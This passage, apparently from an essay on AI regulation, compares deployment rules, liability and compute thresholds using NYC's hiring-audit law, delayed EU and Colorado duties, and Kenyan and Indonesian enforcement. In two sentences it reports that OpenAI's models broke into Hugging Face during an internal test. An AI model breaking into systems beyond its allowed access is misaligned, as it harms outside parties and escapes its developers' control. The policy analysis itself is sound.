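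Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check their customers. Mantzarlis found that the sites still depended on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google. A regulator could use this dependence as a compute threshold uses chips, by focusing on the few firms that many small offenders need. Offenders could move to less scrupulous suppliers, but they would probably lose customers by doing so.

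### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, longer than the EU ban. It lets employers use certain automated tools in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 20 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

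For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices from 13. The study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. The rules apply only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

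The city agency in charge of enforcement did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that an audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance templates, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the agency had found one. Nobody had decided those 17 cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and rarely looked for violations on its own. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

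Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing a law like this. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection and would have to suspect that a tool was used without the required audit. Rejected benefit claimants and tenants have the same problem, which is also why incident databases rarely record harm from predictive systems.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems address part of this problem. Developers can still decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but they must document the decision and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. This would give regulators a list of systems to check, though it would omit those whose developers never registered them.

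### Postponed duties in Europe and Colorado

Those EU duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the EU published a law nine days before that date to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for most uses on the high-risk list, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. A benefits model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal will therefore have no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027.

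According to the recitals, the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that people must wait longer for important safeguards, although public bodies will still have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The delay makes some sense, since duties that nobody can interpret or check would probably have produced paperwork like New York's. But the governments that gave themselves more time were also responsible for much of the preparation.

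Colorado had similar trouble with a law it passed in 2024, one of the broadest American laws of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as imposing a duty of care on developers and users of AI systems. As passed, it required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026, so two years after it passed, nobody yet had a duty under it.

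Illinois took a simpler route by amending its Human Rights Act. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since 1 January 2026 the Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice. Applicants can complain to the agency that already handles discrimination, so the state did not have to create a new one.

### Countries with few regulators

Even rich countries have few people to enforce rules on AI. Ireland's AI Office, which oversees many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, was five months old when the EU's ban on AI "nudification" began (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026). Germany has given its regulator more than 40 new posts to cover the whole AI Act.

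The more organisations a regulator oversees, the less often it can inspect each one. In a hypothetical country where 10,000 organisations use AI for important decisions, ten inspectors who each examined 20 systems a year could examine 200, so each organisation would be inspected once in 50 years. A regulator of frontier developers could examine a dozen companies every year with a much smaller staff. Poorer countries have most of the world's users of generative AI, so they need deployment rules at least as much as richer ones do, but they usually have less money for inspectors.

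Kenya's regulation of lending apps is a useful comparison because the apps often use data from a borrower's phone to predict whether they will repay. Some lenders also sent threatening messages to the contacts of people who paid late. In March 2022 the country's central bank began requiring these lenders to have a licence. Six months later it had licensed 10 of 288 applicants, and two years after that the total was still below 100. In 2023 the data protection commissioner fined the operator of two apps about $20,000 for misusing people's contact details.

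Google gave the licences more force in 2023, when it stopped listing unlicensed lenders in its Kenyan app store. The regulator only had to publish a list of approved companies, and Google did the daily checking. Borrowers can still install apps from elsewhere, and the licensing rules deal more with abusive conduct than with errors in the scores. Even so, Kenya's regulators achieved more through one large company than they could have by pursuing hundreds of lenders separately.

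Indonesia and Malaysia, both middle-income countries, acted faster than the EU against Grok. They were the first governments to block access to it, on 10 and 11 January 2026, and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Blocking a service requires few staff and no technical knowledge of the model. However, it also cuts off harmless users, and people can get round it with software that hides their location. Nobody has measured whether either block reduced the number of images. Pressure on X from several larger governments at the same time probably helped, and a small country acting alone might have less influence.

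Neither method is much use against a small service abroad. About five in six visits to the ten largest nudification sites come from outside the EU. If a site responds to the European ban by blocking European visitors, people in Nairobi or Jakarta gain no protection.

### Rare catastrophes

Supporters of compute thresholds have good reason to doubt that deployment rules could prevent a catastrophe, because such rules usually come after the harm. The nudification ban took effect eleven months after the Grok images appeared, and years after similar apps did. Open-weight models have been matching frontier models within three to eight months, so a dangerous ability could be free to download before legislators had finished responding to its first misuse. A late rule still protects later victims of everyday harm, but it may have little left to prevent after a mass-casualty attack.

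Rules on use can also take effect too late to address dangers inside a laboratory. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A ban on using AI to build biological weapons also will not deter someone willing to commit murder.

Liability, the duty to pay for damage, has a different weakness. Suppose a small company with assets of $10 million has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10,000. It has a reason to spend up to $10,000 a year on prevention, although spending up to $10 million would be worthwhile for society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, but insurers have no past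 AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

The argument for deployment rules is that they can cover systems that a training-compute threshold never will. Regulators have dealt with some of these systems under laws older than modern AI. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused, under a general law against age discrimination, of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. New York City's bias audits would not have detected this, because they measure only race and gender.

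In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system, so the objection about lateness applies here too. Earlier reports of harm might have shortened the delay. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if governments collected such reports about AI, existing regulators could often act on them without new powers.

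Liability also works better for everyday harm than for catastrophes. A hospital, employer or bank can usually pay for the damage its software does, and it can choose a safer product or check the results. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore influence thousands of organisations that no inspector will visit, if victims can find out that AI was involved.

Rare attacks call for defences that work equally well against a small model, a frontier model or a skilled human. A company can check orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous viruses without knowing which model, if any, helped the customer. Hugging Face stopped the break-in before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

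Governments can require some of these defences by law, such as by making hospitals and water companies fix known software flaws by a set deadline. Such a rule would cover many organisations, so it would need more inspectors than New York City assigned to hiring software. There are fewer DNA suppliers, so a rule requiring them to screen orders would be easier to enforce, but it would have to apply in every country where an attacker could place an order.
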